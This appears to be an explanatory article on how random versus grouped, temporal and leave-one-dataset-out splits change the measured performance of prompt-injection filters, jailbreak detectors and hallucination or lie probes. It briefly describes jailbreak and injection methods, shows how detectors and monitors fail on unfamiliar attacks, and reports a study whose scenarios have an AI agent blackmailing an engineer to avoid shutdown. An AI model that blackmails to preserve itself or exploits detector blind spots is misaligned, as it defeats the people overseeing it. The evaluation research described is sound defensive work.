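# How the choice of held-out split changes the results of AI safety and honesty evaluations

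## Held-out tests in safety and honesty evaluation

A safety or honesty evaluation of an AI system usually gives a score on examples that its developers kept out of training, and the score depends on how they picked those examples. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a classifier to recognize text meant to hijack a language model. It classified 100% of the test examples correctly when they were picked at random, and about 75% when three kinds of attack were missing from the training data. The two tests used the same model and settings and differed only in the split, the rule that divides examples into those for training or tuning and those for testing.

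Developers train chatbots and agents to refuse requests for things like weapon instructions. A refusal is a mistake if the request was harmless. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training, for instance with a role-play or a string of odd characters after the request. According to *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), prompt injection instead exploits an AI agent's inability to separate its user's instructions from untrusted data it is processing, such as an email or a web page.

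In honesty evaluations, a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by the evidence. Experiments often use a cruder measure. For example, *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) counted an answer as hallucinated when automatic similarity measures rated it too different from a reference answer. In a lie, by contrast, the model gives a false answer even though its internal states, or its replies in another setting, indicate that it had the right one.

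A detector is any classifier that flags false, deceptive or harmful text. Guard models, such as Meta's LlamaGuard and PromptGuard, are detectors that screen the prompts or answers of another model. Probes are small detectors trained on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. One of Fomin's probes is a plain logistic regression on the activations of a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message.

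### Why researchers hold examples out

A classifier with enough parameters can memorize its training examples and their labels. It could then score perfectly on those examples and still fail on every new prompt. So researchers set some examples aside, train on the rest, and report the classifier's score on the held-out examples.

A random split assigns each example to training or test by chance, regardless of what it shares with other examples. This is the default in machine learning. If future cases come from the same source as the collected ones, in the same proportions, the score on a random test set estimates future performance with only sampling error. But attackers who meet a working filter write something new, and users ask about events that happened after the data were collected, so future cases differ from the collected ones.

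The collected data can also inflate scores on a random split. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, a paper on a software library for building splits, describe how near-duplicates land on both sides of a random split, so that a model can score well by interpolating between training examples that resemble the test examples. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches training and raises the score. The data can contain shortcuts too, which are features that predict the label in the data at hand but are not the property under test. In Fomin's benchmark of attacks and ordinary prompts, six of the 17 constituent datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a feature that identifies one of these datasets, such as the layout of an email, also identifies the label. After a random split, that feature predicts the label as well in testing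 as it did in training.

Researchers disagree about whether to abandon random splits. Larson and Shah recount two criticisms of how evaluations split data. Gorman and Bedrick showed in 2019 that fixed "standard" splits can rank systems misleadingly, and they called for repeated random splits instead. Søgaard and colleagues replied in 2021 that random splits are too easy. The criticisms are compatible, since the first is that a single partition can favor some systems by chance, and the second concerns how closely the training and test data resemble each other. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) conclude in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers, that the split determines which kind of generalization an evaluation measures and should be chosen to suit the evaluation's purpose.

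### Detection rate, false positive rate and AUROC

Most detectors output a score, and an operator picks the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. The detection rate is the share of positive examples (attacks, lies, hallucinations) that score above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or truthful examples that score above it.

Suppose a detector gives four attacks the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless prompts the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four attacks, a detection rate of 75%, and flags one of the five harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 20%. At a threshold of 0.75, it flags no harmless prompts but misses a second attack.

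The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The 4 attacks and 5 harmless prompts in the example above form 20 pairs. The attack scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector orders more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

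Accuracy, the share of all examples that the detector classifies correctly, has no such fixed score for guessing. In Akhi's stricter test set, 811 of the 1,229 prompts are attacks, so a rule that calls every prompt an attack is 66% accurate. The classifier's accuracy is 75%, only about nine points higher.

A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss nearly all attacks at a given threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a jailbreak detector called MTK on Llama-3 against an attack that appends an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. The AUROC was 0.918, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught only 0.2% of the attacks. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top few percent, where the threshold sat. On Llama-2, detection of the same attack rose from 11% to 100% when the false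 positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Comparing splits by AUROC shows how well a detector ranks examples on each split, but anyone deploying the detector also needs its detection rate at a stated false positive rate.

### Held out from what

The simplest case is a test held out from a detector's training data. Whoever trains the detector has the training examples and can check the test for any of them.

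When a test measures a language model's own behavior, whether the test is held out depends on what that model was trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested models on fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Some of its experiments trained the model on scenarios built to resemble the test. After such training, the test is no longer held out in any useful sense, even if no scenario appears in both sets. A model can also be exposed to a test by reading about it during pretraining, but the study could rule this out because its models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were pretrained before Anthropic published the scenarios.

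Outsiders can seldom establish that a benchmark was held out, because developers rarely disclose their training data in full. Dhar and colleagues note that this makes it hard to establish exposure and to tell memorization from generalization. One partial check is to compare the probability that a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to a shuffled copy. A clearly higher probability for the published order is evidence of exposure, but the lack of one does not rule out exposure to paraphrases or safety training on similar prompts. A third party who finds that a commercial model refuses nearly every prompt in a public benchmark therefore cannot verify that the benchmark was held out. People who build probes face the same problem, because they know what the probe was trained on but often don't know what the underlying model was trained on.

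A test should also be held out from tuning. If researchers use test scores to choose a threshold, a probe's layer or a prompt's wording, they select partly for luck, and the reported score is too high. The usual remedy is to set aside a third portion of data for tuning, but the choice of that portion can also change the results. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection, to set thresholds that would flag 5% of such prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, the detector MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The calibration sample was small, but the researchers estimated that chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real-user prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

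The jump in false alarms can be larger. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, a tuned threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 69 of 192 from one model and 15 of 192 from another. Templates and formats changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Four kinds of split

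A random split estimates how well a classifier will do on more examples of the kind already collected, but it is less reliable when the examples come in related groups. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes a dataset for training classifiers to judge whether answers are harmful, in which 16 models answered every question. Splitting the rows at random would put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, and a classifier could learn which questions tend to produce harmful answers without judging the answers themselves.

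A grouped split prevents this by putting all examples that share an attribute on the same side of the split. *Do Encoders Suffice?* groups examples by question. Examples can also be grouped by topic, so that the test topics do not occur in training (a topic split), by type of attack (an attack-type split), or by source. Leave-one-dataset-out groups them by source. Researchers train on all datasets but one, test on that one, and repeat for each dataset.

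The effect of the split depends on the detector's input. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports on detectors that monitor an agent's calls to outside tools. With only metadata about the calls as input, AUROC was 0.898 on a random split and 0.640 when no task appeared on both sides of the split. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector could learn to recognize the tasks. With the content of the calls as input, AUROC was 0.992 on the random split and 0.891 on the stricter one. The split gap, which is the drop in AUROC from the looser split to the stricter one, was 0.258 with metadata and 0.101 with content.

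A temporal split uses examples from before a chosen date for training and later ones for testing. Larson and Shah mention its use in drug research, where chemists train on past compounds and test on newer ones. The split reproduces the order in which a deployed system encounters cases, but it doesn't separate the effects of the different things that changed over the period. With language models, the date must be later than the end of both the model's own training data and the detector's.

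An adversarial split uses a test set that people wrote or selected because systems fail on it. Larson and Shah instead use "adversarial" for splits that make the test set unlike the training set. Their results show that such a split doesn't always make the test harder, so the two meanings should be kept separate. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, one of their methods produced training and test sets that a classifier could tell apart with an AUROC of 0.995. The training sentences averaged 7.2 words and the test sentences 15.3. Accuracy at judging sentiment did not fall, but the same method lowered accuracy by 36 points on another text dataset.

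### When a different split reverses a conclusion

Stricter splits usually lower scores, but a lower score alone does not overturn a conclusion. Fomin's probe fell from an AUROC of 0.996 under cross-validation, a repeated random split, to 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out. That drop matters to anyone who relied on the first number, but the probe still separates attacks from harmless prompts far better than chance. The detector in the tool-call study also stays above chance, despite a larger gap of 0.258. A reversal occurs when changing the split changes the conclusion about which system is better, whether a detector beats chance, or whether an intervention worked.

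Changing the split can reverse the ranking of two methods when their scores differ modestly. Sharma and colleagues compared two hallucination detectors, HARP and ACT-ViT, on answers that the model Qwen2.5-7B gave to questions about short passages. HARP led by 0.918 to 0.868 when answers were split at random, but ACT-ViT led by 0.828 to 0.799 when all answers to a question were kept on the same side of the split. ACT-ViT's lead is about as large as the spread between HARP's runs, so it is weak evidence that ACT-ViT is better, but HARP's advantage clearly disappeared. Their own detector, LOTUS, beat HARP by 0.947 to 0.918 under the random split and by 0.879 to 0.799 under the split by question, although both detectors scored lower under the second.

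A detector can also drop to chance or below. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, but one fell to about 0.28 on other kinds. Chance is 0.5, so this probe tended to score false statements as more truthful than true ones. Its training prompts had told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against the instruction and counted as lies. The probe probably applied the same reversal to ordinary statements.

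The last form tests interventions. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios close to their blackmail test, misaligned behavior fell on that test but not on held-out automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

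## Deciding what to hold out

Evaluators can choose a split by writing down the claim that the score has to support, identifying what will be new when the system is in use, and holding out that unit. If the claim is that a detector recognizes harmful answers to questions that were not in its training data, no question should appear in both training and test. If annotators labeled a random tenth of last year's chat logs and the detector only has to label the rest, a random split is the right test, because the remaining logs are the same kind of data as the labeled ones.

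### Units from small to large

An example in a safety dataset usually belongs to several groups at once. An answer belongs to a question, which falls under a topic and may concern a particular person or company or come from a template. The example also comes from a particular dataset, and it may use a known type of attack and date from a known period. No group of existing examples can substitute for a deliberate opponent, who looks at how the detector responds and then chooses the next prompt.

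This order is only rough, because the units overlap. One template can serve many topics, and one type of attack can appear in many datasets. Holding out some templates, for example, doesn't guarantee that their topics are held out too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes a mistake of this sort in a study that used a small pilot set of math problems to predict how precise a larger evaluation would be. The study first split the problem templates separately within each difficulty level, so no template was on both sides. But the same original question could have templates at two or three levels. In each of 20 splits, at least 28 of the pilot's roughly 35 original questions also appeared on the held-out side through a template at another level. Splitting by original question instead gave less support to one of the study's corrections, though this may be partly because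 the new pilot had fewer questions.

Templates can also make a test set look far larger than it is. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) reports on a classifier meant to judge from a patient's message how urgently the patient needs care. A program added greetings, durations and closing lines to each original sentence, which turned one sentence about a fever and rash into 446 rows with the same label. One evaluation set had 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Bayizere counts these as nine observations, too few to support any conclusion.

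Types of attack need separate treatment because resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to another. *aiXamine* (2026), which tests language models on many kinds of safety task, found a 47-point gap across categories in its jailbreak tests, compared with about 17 points in its ordinary safety tests. An average over known jailbreaks can hide a category in which the model nearly always fails.

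The table pairs common claims with the split that tests each one.

| Claim | Split that tests it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The detector will do as well on more examples from the same collection | Random split, repeated | Anything new in kind |
| It judges answers, and has not just learned which questions draw bad ones | Grouped split by question | New topics and sources |
| It works for people or companies absent from the data | Grouped split by person or entity | Templates and topics that the old and new entities share |
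| It works on wording that its developers did not generate | Grouped split by template or source sentence | Other writers' templates |
| It works on new subjects | Topic split | Data that someone else collected in another format |
| It works on data from another source | Leave-one-dataset-out | Attack types that no dataset contains; later changes |
| It catches unfamiliar kinds of attack | Attack-type split | Attacks unlike all the known types; false alarms on new harmless traffic |
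| It will still work next quarter | Temporal split | Changes that begin after the test period |
| It withstands people who are trying to beat it | New attacks written against the finished detector | More skilled or persistent attackers; ordinary traffic |

Testing a claim may require combining more than one kind of held-out split. For example, testing "It will work for new customers next quarter" requires data that is later than the training data and includes only customers absent from it.

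### What theory says about new data

A theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, shows what a score on old data leaves out. Their running example is a spam filter trained on one group of users' email and then given to a new user. For any detector *h* from a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features:

error of *h* on new data ≤ error of *h* on old data + *D* + λ

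*D* is a distance between the old and new data. Two detectors in the class may disagree more often on one dataset than on the other, and *D* is the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs. λ is the lowest sum of old-data error and new-data error that any single detector in the class can reach. The full theorem adds a term for estimating *D* from a finite sample.

The argument compares *h* with the best single detector, *h\**. On a new prompt, *h* can be wrong only if *h\** is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most *D* higher on new prompts than on old ones, and on old prompts they disagree only when one of them is wrong. The error of *h* on new prompts is therefore at most its error on old prompts, plus *D*, plus λ, which is the sum of *h\**'s errors on old and new prompts. If the error of *h* on old prompts is 2%, *D* is 10 points and λ is 3%,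 its error on new prompts is at most 15%.

For a safety detector, a random split estimates only the first term. *D* depends on how the new prompts differ from the old ones, counting only differences that can change how often two detectors in the class disagree. λ depends on whether one rule fits both sets of labels. Suppose a company starts to prohibit requests for malware analysis that it used to allow. The same prompt then has opposite labels in the two periods, so no detector that reads only the prompt can be right in both, and more training on old data won't help.

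The bound only limits how large the error can be, so a large distance between the training and test sets doesn't necessarily mean a large error. On the film-review split, Larson and Shah could tell training sentences from test sentences almost perfectly, yet accuracy held. They recommend reporting how dissimilar the two sets are alongside the accuracy.

In practice, people can seldom compute the bound. Estimating λ takes labeled new data, and anyone with enough of that could measure the detector's error directly. Finding *D* exactly is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones, but this gives a lower limit on the distance, and the theorem requires an upper one. They tested the approximation on product reviews, using clothing reviews as the new data. Training on more distant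 product types produced more errors, so the distance was informative. But for books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of random guessing. For next quarter's attacks, nobody has even the unlabeled sample that the approximation requires.

### Leave-one-domain-out testing

The practical substitute for new data is to hold out some of the existing data. Leave-one-domain-out testing works like leave-one-dataset-out, but a domain can be any set of examples with a common origin, such as photographs or sketches in image recognition. Fomin credits the protocol to two papers and applies it to datasets of prompt attacks, where it lowered the scores of every model tested. Both papers built on older practice, and the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) cites other work for the rule.

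*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time. Most of the methods were designed to cope with unseen domains, but under the same conditions, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also show how much a comparison can change when researchers tune each method's settings on the test domain. In one of their datasets, the color of handwritten digits predicts the label differently in each domain. Invariant risk minimization, a method designed to ignore such unstable cues, scored 51.8% against 52.0% for ordinary training when they chose settings using held-back examples from the training domains. When they used the test domain instead, it scored 70.2% against 58.5%. They call the second procedure "oracle" selection and do not accept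 it as valid benchmarking. One remedy is to hold out a training domain as well and choose settings on that. This assumes that the training and test domains are drawn from one larger population of domains, which is doubtful for attacks, since attackers have reason to use methods from outside that population.

The same rule applies to whatever a safety system is compared with. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studies routers, which send each request to one of several language models to try to get the safest answer. Routers are usually compared with the best single model. With 44 models to choose from and whole categories of harm held out, the router's harm rate was 8.2%. It beat the single model that did best on the training categories, which had a rate of 11.3% on the test categories. The single model that did best on the test categories had a rate of 0%, but nobody could have picked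 it in advance. Depending on how many models were available, picking the comparison model on the test data instead of the training data lowered its harm rate by 4.5 to 11.3 points with categories held out, but by only 0.3 to 3.0 points under random splits.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the second paper that Fomin credits, moved from artificial domains to ones that occur in practice. It assembled ten datasets split by units such as hospital, camera or code repository. A tumor detector was 93.2% accurate on new images from the hospitals in its training data but 70.3% on images from another hospital. Most developers cannot collect data from a new hospital for every experiment, so the benchmark provides a separate set of unfamiliar domains for tuning and keeps the test domains for the final run.

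Koh and colleagues also warn that a drop in score can mean that the new domain is harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out in a photograph. So they trained a second model on a mixture that included some images from the test regions, and scored both on images from those regions. The second model reached 63.3% and the first 49.6%, a gap that harder images cannot explain. The same check would show whether a jailbreak detector fails on a held-out dataset because the dataset is unfamiliar or because its attacks are subtle.

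These gaps are weak evidence of how often a new domain lowers performance, because the benchmark included only datasets with a large drop. On one excluded dataset, a model identifying objects in driving scenes lost little performance when the weather, time or location changed.

### The case for keeping random splits

Researchers in language processing had a related argument at about the same time. For years they had used one fixed split of *Wall Street Journal* articles to compare part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained six taggers on twenty random splits. The Stanford tagger was significantly better than the LAPOS tagger on the fixed split, but on only one of the twenty random splits, and on two it was worse. When researchers keep publishing whatever wins on one test set, they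 select partly for luck, and repeated random splits reveal this.

They also noticed that accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits, and suggested that this was because shuffling individual sentences spreads words concentrated in one article across the training and test sets. In the fixed split, for example, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article and once in the test set.

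Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, considered that advantage the main problem. For seven language tasks, they compared scores on several kinds of split with scores on new text from similar sources, such as a different newswire or the next day's tweets. One task was to detect whether two neighboring words had been swapped. The classifier made 81% fewer errors than guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on new text. Random splits also misranked two versions of a tagger. Removing one layer lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on new text.

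Deliberately hard splits gave estimates closer to true performance on average, but not reliably. Splits that made the test text as different as possible from the training text still overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks. For emoji prediction, they underestimated it, giving a score worse than guessing, and the random split came closer to the result on new tweets. Søgaard and colleagues therefore prefer several independently collected test sets, and recommend biased splits only when those are unavailable.

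Repeating a grouped split with different groups held out guards against both a lucky partition and an overly optimistic forecast.

### Will a prompt filter hold next quarter?

Suppose a firm runs an AI agent that answers customers' emails, with a filter that blocks prompt injections. At the end of September, the firm has labeled messages from January onward and wants to know whether the filter will keep working well through December. It has to turn this question into a claim that a test could contradict, for instance that from October to December the filter will catch at least 90% of attacks and flag at most 1% of harmless messages.

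The filter will certainly be used on a new period, so the main test splits the data by time. The firm trains a copy of the filter on January to March, chooses its threshold on April to June, and tests it once on July to September. If the filter relies on a language model, that model's training data should also end before July. Most customers will be the same as before, so the firm need not hold them out, though it should report false alarms separately for customers who joined after June. Old attack templates will also recur, and removing them all from the test would make it harder than the real task. But a single detection rate could hide a failure on new templates, so the firm should keep the old ones and report one rate for templates that occur in the earlier data and another for those that do not.

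One past quarter may include few new kinds of attack, so the firm can also split the data by attack type. It removes each known type from training in turn and measures how much of that type the filter still catches. The estimate will be rough if there are only a handful of types, however many messages each contains.

A random split of all nine months trains the filter on August's attacks and tests it on near-copies of them, so the AUROC and its narrow margin of error don't apply to October. The same is true of a false positive rate measured on shuffled messages and a ranking of filters by their random-split scores. The random split can still reveal a broken filter, since one that fails on familiar attacks is unlikely to catch new ones. It also provides the first number needed to calculate the split gap.

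None of these tests includes attackers who study the filter. Koh and colleagues exclude such cases from their benchmark because the data would depend on the model being tested. If the firm wants its claim to cover those attackers, it has to give people access to the finished filter and a fixed amount of time to beat it. Otherwise, it should limit the claim to attacks written without its filter in mind.

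## Random splits and hallucination detectors

Datasets for training hallucination detectors often contain several answers to each question, several questions about the same person, or a mixture of tasks with very different error rates. After a random split, a detector can use any of these to score well on the test answers without judging whether they are true.

### Several answers to the same question

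Researchers often sample several answers to each question, because a model that is unsure will get some right and others wrong. Sharma and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and compared two ways of putting 75% of the data into training. An answer-level split assigns each answer separately, while a question-level split keeps all ten answers to a question together.

Under the answer-level split, a question stays on one side only if all ten of its answers land there. Each answer goes into training with probability 0.75, so the chance that all ten do is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056. The chance that all ten go into the test set is 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. In every other case the question is on both sides, and the probability of that is

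1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

The share Sharma and colleagues observed ranged from 92.6% to 95.7%. They trained only on questions the model had answered correctly at least once, so the figures cover those questions.

With *k* answers per question and a training share of *p*, the expected share of questions with answers in both training and test is 1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For two answers per question and a 75% training share, this is only 37.5%, but that figure understates the problem, because a test answer benefits if any other answer to its question is in training. That is true of 75% of test answers when each question has two answers, and of all but about four in a million when each has ten.

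The overlap helps because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. A detector could ignore the answer, look up the question, and output the share of that question's training answers that were false. If seven of the eight training answers were false, it would rate the two held-out answers as probably false, and it would usually be right. On a new question, it could only guess. A real probe can learn something similar because the activations it reads depend on the question as well as the answer.

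HARP is a detector that uses the model's final-layer activations along a small set of directions. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, its AUROC with Qwen2.5-7B was 0.810 under the answer-level split and 0.677, or 13.3 points lower, under the question-level split. Both splits used the same answers, labels and training procedure. The training and test sets were also nearly the same size under both splits, so a reader could not tell from the sizes which split produced a score. HARP's released code splits by answer, and its published score on this dataset is 0.840. The code for ACT-ViT, a detector that uses activations from many layers and tokens at once, splits answers in a similar way.

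The table gives the AUROC of three detectors with Qwen2.5-7B, first for the answer-level split and then for the question-level split. LOTUS is Sharma and colleagues' own detector.

| Dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.810 → 0.677 | 0.829 → 0.791 | 0.911 → 0.793 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.852 → 0.775 | 0.876 → 0.854 | 0.940 → 0.878 |
| TriviaQA | 0.925 → 0.888 | 0.936 → 0.928 | 0.941 → 0.917 |
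| TyDiQA-GP | 0.918 → 0.799 | 0.868 → 0.828 | 0.947 → 0.879 |

Every score fell, but ACT-ViT lost the least, so some comparisons changed. On NQ-Open, LOTUS led ACT-ViT by eight points under the answer-level split and was level with it under the question-level split. The question-level result is noisy because the test set had only about 280 correct answers and both detectors' scores varied by more than five points between runs. On TriviaQA, where the runs agreed closely, LOTUS went from half a point ahead to one point behind.

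On TyDiQA-GP, a set of questions about short passages, HARP also lost its lead over ACT-ViT with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. HARP was 0.9 points ahead under the answer-level split, which is within the spread between runs, but 4.4 points behind under the question-level split, which is well outside that spread.

### Telling answers apart within a question

Holding out questions stops a detector from recalling particular questions, but it can still recognize hard ones. A new question about an obscure date may resemble training questions that the model got wrong. The detector can then give all ten answers to that question a high score without distinguishing the false ones from the correct ones. This can raise ordinary AUROC, which pools all the answers and so compares false answers to one question with correct answers to another.

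Within-question AUROC uses only pairs of one false and one correct answer to the same question, and counts them as ordinary AUROC does. A question with five false and five correct answers contributes 25 pairs, and one with one false and nine correct answers contributes nine. A question whose answers are all false or all correct contributes none. A detector that gives every answer to the same question the same score gets 0.5, however high its pooled AUROC.

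On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HARP had a pooled AUROC of 0.775 and a within-question AUROC of 0.678 with Qwen2.5-7B, both with questions held out. Much of its pooled score therefore came from differences between questions rather than between answers to the same question. LOTUS had a smaller drop, from 0.878 pooled to 0.821 within-question. On TyDiQA-GP, HARP's within-question AUROC (0.827) was higher than its pooled AUROC (0.799), so recognizing hard questions can't explain its score.

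Which figure matters depends on what the detector is used for. Recognizing a hard question is useful if an application only has to decide when to show a warning, but it does not help to pick the best of ten candidate answers. Some detectors produce one score per question, for instance by measuring how much the sampled answers disagree. These detectors get 0.5 within questions by construction, and the choice between an answer-level and a question-level split does not affect them.

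### Several questions about the same person

Questions can overlap too. ScientistQA, in which a model chooses between two scientists based on facts such as their awards, education and positions, includes several questions about the same person. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared two detectors on it. One was a probe on the activations of a middle layer. The other, their own, finds the phrase that most affects the model's choice, deletes it, and measures how the remaining phrases affect the choice. They expected that deleting a misleading phrase would often let the model recover the right answer, whereas deleting the phrase behind a correct answer would leave it uncertain.

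Both detectors were tested on questions about facts that Llama-3.1-8B demonstrably knew. Under a random split they scored nearly the same, with an AUROC of 0.917 for the phrase-deletion detector and 0.904 for the probe. When no person appeared in both training and test, the phrase-deletion detector scored 0.908 and the probe 0.765. A developer who saw only the random-split results could reasonably choose the probe, because the phrase-deletion detector has to run the model many times per question. On questions about new people, the developer would then have the detector with an AUROC 0.14 lower.

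The test set had 1,077 questions in 335 groups, or about three questions per person. For a person with three questions, a random split with 80% in training puts questions about that person in both training and test only 48% of the time. But 96% of the test questions about such people have at least one other question about the same person in training, because the chance that the other two both land in the test set is only 4%.

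Tong and colleagues point out that the evaluation procedure changed along with the split. The random-split scores are averages over separate test sets, each with a fifth of the questions. The scores with people held out come from five-fold cross-validation, which tests every question once. They therefore say only that the probe's larger drop is compatible with its random-split score being inflated by having the same people in the training and test sets. The phrase-deletion detector's score fell only 0.9 points under a similar change of procedure, so the procedure is unlikely to explain most of the probe's 14-point drop, though it could affect the two detectors differently.

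The paper also gives two values for the probe's score with people held out, 0.765 in a table and 0.730 in the text, both far below 0.904. In some of the same table's results for two other language models, the probe wins under the random split and loses badly with people held out. But according to the text, the researchers did not complete those runs, so they are poor evidence of a reversal.

### Tasks with different error rates

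A random split can mislead even when no question or person appears on both sides. Suppose a test set has 100 answers about medicine, 80 of them false, and 100 about geography, 20 of them false. A rule based only on the subject scores every medical answer 1 and every geography answer 0.

The 100 false and 100 true answers form 10,000 pairs. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them, the false answer is medical and the true one is about geography, so the rule orders them correctly. In 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, the subjects are reversed and the rule orders them incorrectly. In the other 3,200 pairs, both answers are about the same subject, so they tie and count for half a point each. The AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.8. Within medicine or geography alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. A random split preserves each subject's error rate in training and test, so a detector can learn this rule and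 score 0.8.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem in RAGTruth, a standard benchmark for answers that should be based on supplied text. It contains 17,790 answers that people checked for unsupported content. The answers come from three tasks: answering everyday questions from short passages, summarizing news, and data-to-text writing, in which a model describes a business from structured data such as its address and opening hours.

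ReDeEP had the best published results on RAGTruth. It estimates how much the model draws on the supplied text, by measuring attention, and how much it draws on knowledge from training, by measuring how far certain layers change its predictions. Its developers reported only pooled results. Dubanowska and colleagues computed its AUROC for each task:

| Model | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summarization | All tasks pooled |
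|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For each model, the pooled score is higher than the score on any single task. With Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP did worse than guessing on data-to-text.

This is because models made far more errors on the data-to-text task. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. It had a pooled AUROC of 0.71, against 0.73 for ReDeEP and 0.75 for a ReDeEP variant that works on chunks of text. The rule's scores also correlated more strongly with the labels than those of either ReDeEP version.

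The rule's AUROC can be reproduced by hand. In the test portion, the error rates on the three tasks were 82%, 35% and 34%. If each task supplies equally many answers, the rule catches 54% of the hallucinations and flags 12% of the sound answers. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of the share of hallucinations it catches and the share of sound answers it doesn't flag, which here is (0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71.

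A detector that reads activations can easily recognize the task. Data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a data format full of braces and field names, and a simple probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified those prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. This doesn't prove ReDeEP relies on the format, because ReDeEP uses particular measurements rather than the full activations. ReDeEP's low scores on the separate tasks are better evidence that it mostly tells tasks apart.

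Detectors still have some ability to detect hallucinations within individual tasks. A plain logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.80 when the tasks were pooled, and between 0.64 and 0.69 on individual tasks. It beat ReDeEP on each task and overall.

Dubanowska and colleagues do not blame the dataset. The original RAGTruth paper and several later ones reported results by task, but others pooled results across tasks. Anyone who has the scores and task labels can do the same check without retraining.

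### Pooling can also hide a working detector

Mixing domains can also lower a detector's score. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested statistics that describe how spread out a model's activations are. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of events, and how often a word occurs in a list. One statistic detected large errors with an AUROC of 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting, but 0.57 on all three together. Its typical value differed more between domains than between right and wrong answers, so a correct answer in one domain could easily score higher than a wrong one in another.

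They fixed this by comparing each answer with copies in which they had changed the number slightly, for example from 2438 to 2439 or 2433. The adjusted score measures how much the original stands out from its copies. For small errors, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96. On counting, the raw statistic was barely better than guessing, so the adjustment probably also improved detection within subjects.

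The experiment is artificial. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, every answer was a number, and they reported the best layer for each result, which makes the figures too high. But it is enough to show that a low pooled score is no more conclusive than a high one. A pooled AUROC should be reported with the AUROC for each domain.

### Trying the same detectors on other data

Scores by task within RAGTruth do not show whether a detector works on other data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The detectors included SAPLMA, an earlier truthfulness probe that also fails on negated sentences. AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, with ReDeEP at 0.52. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detectors did little better than chance even though the format resembles RAGTruth's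 own question-answering task.

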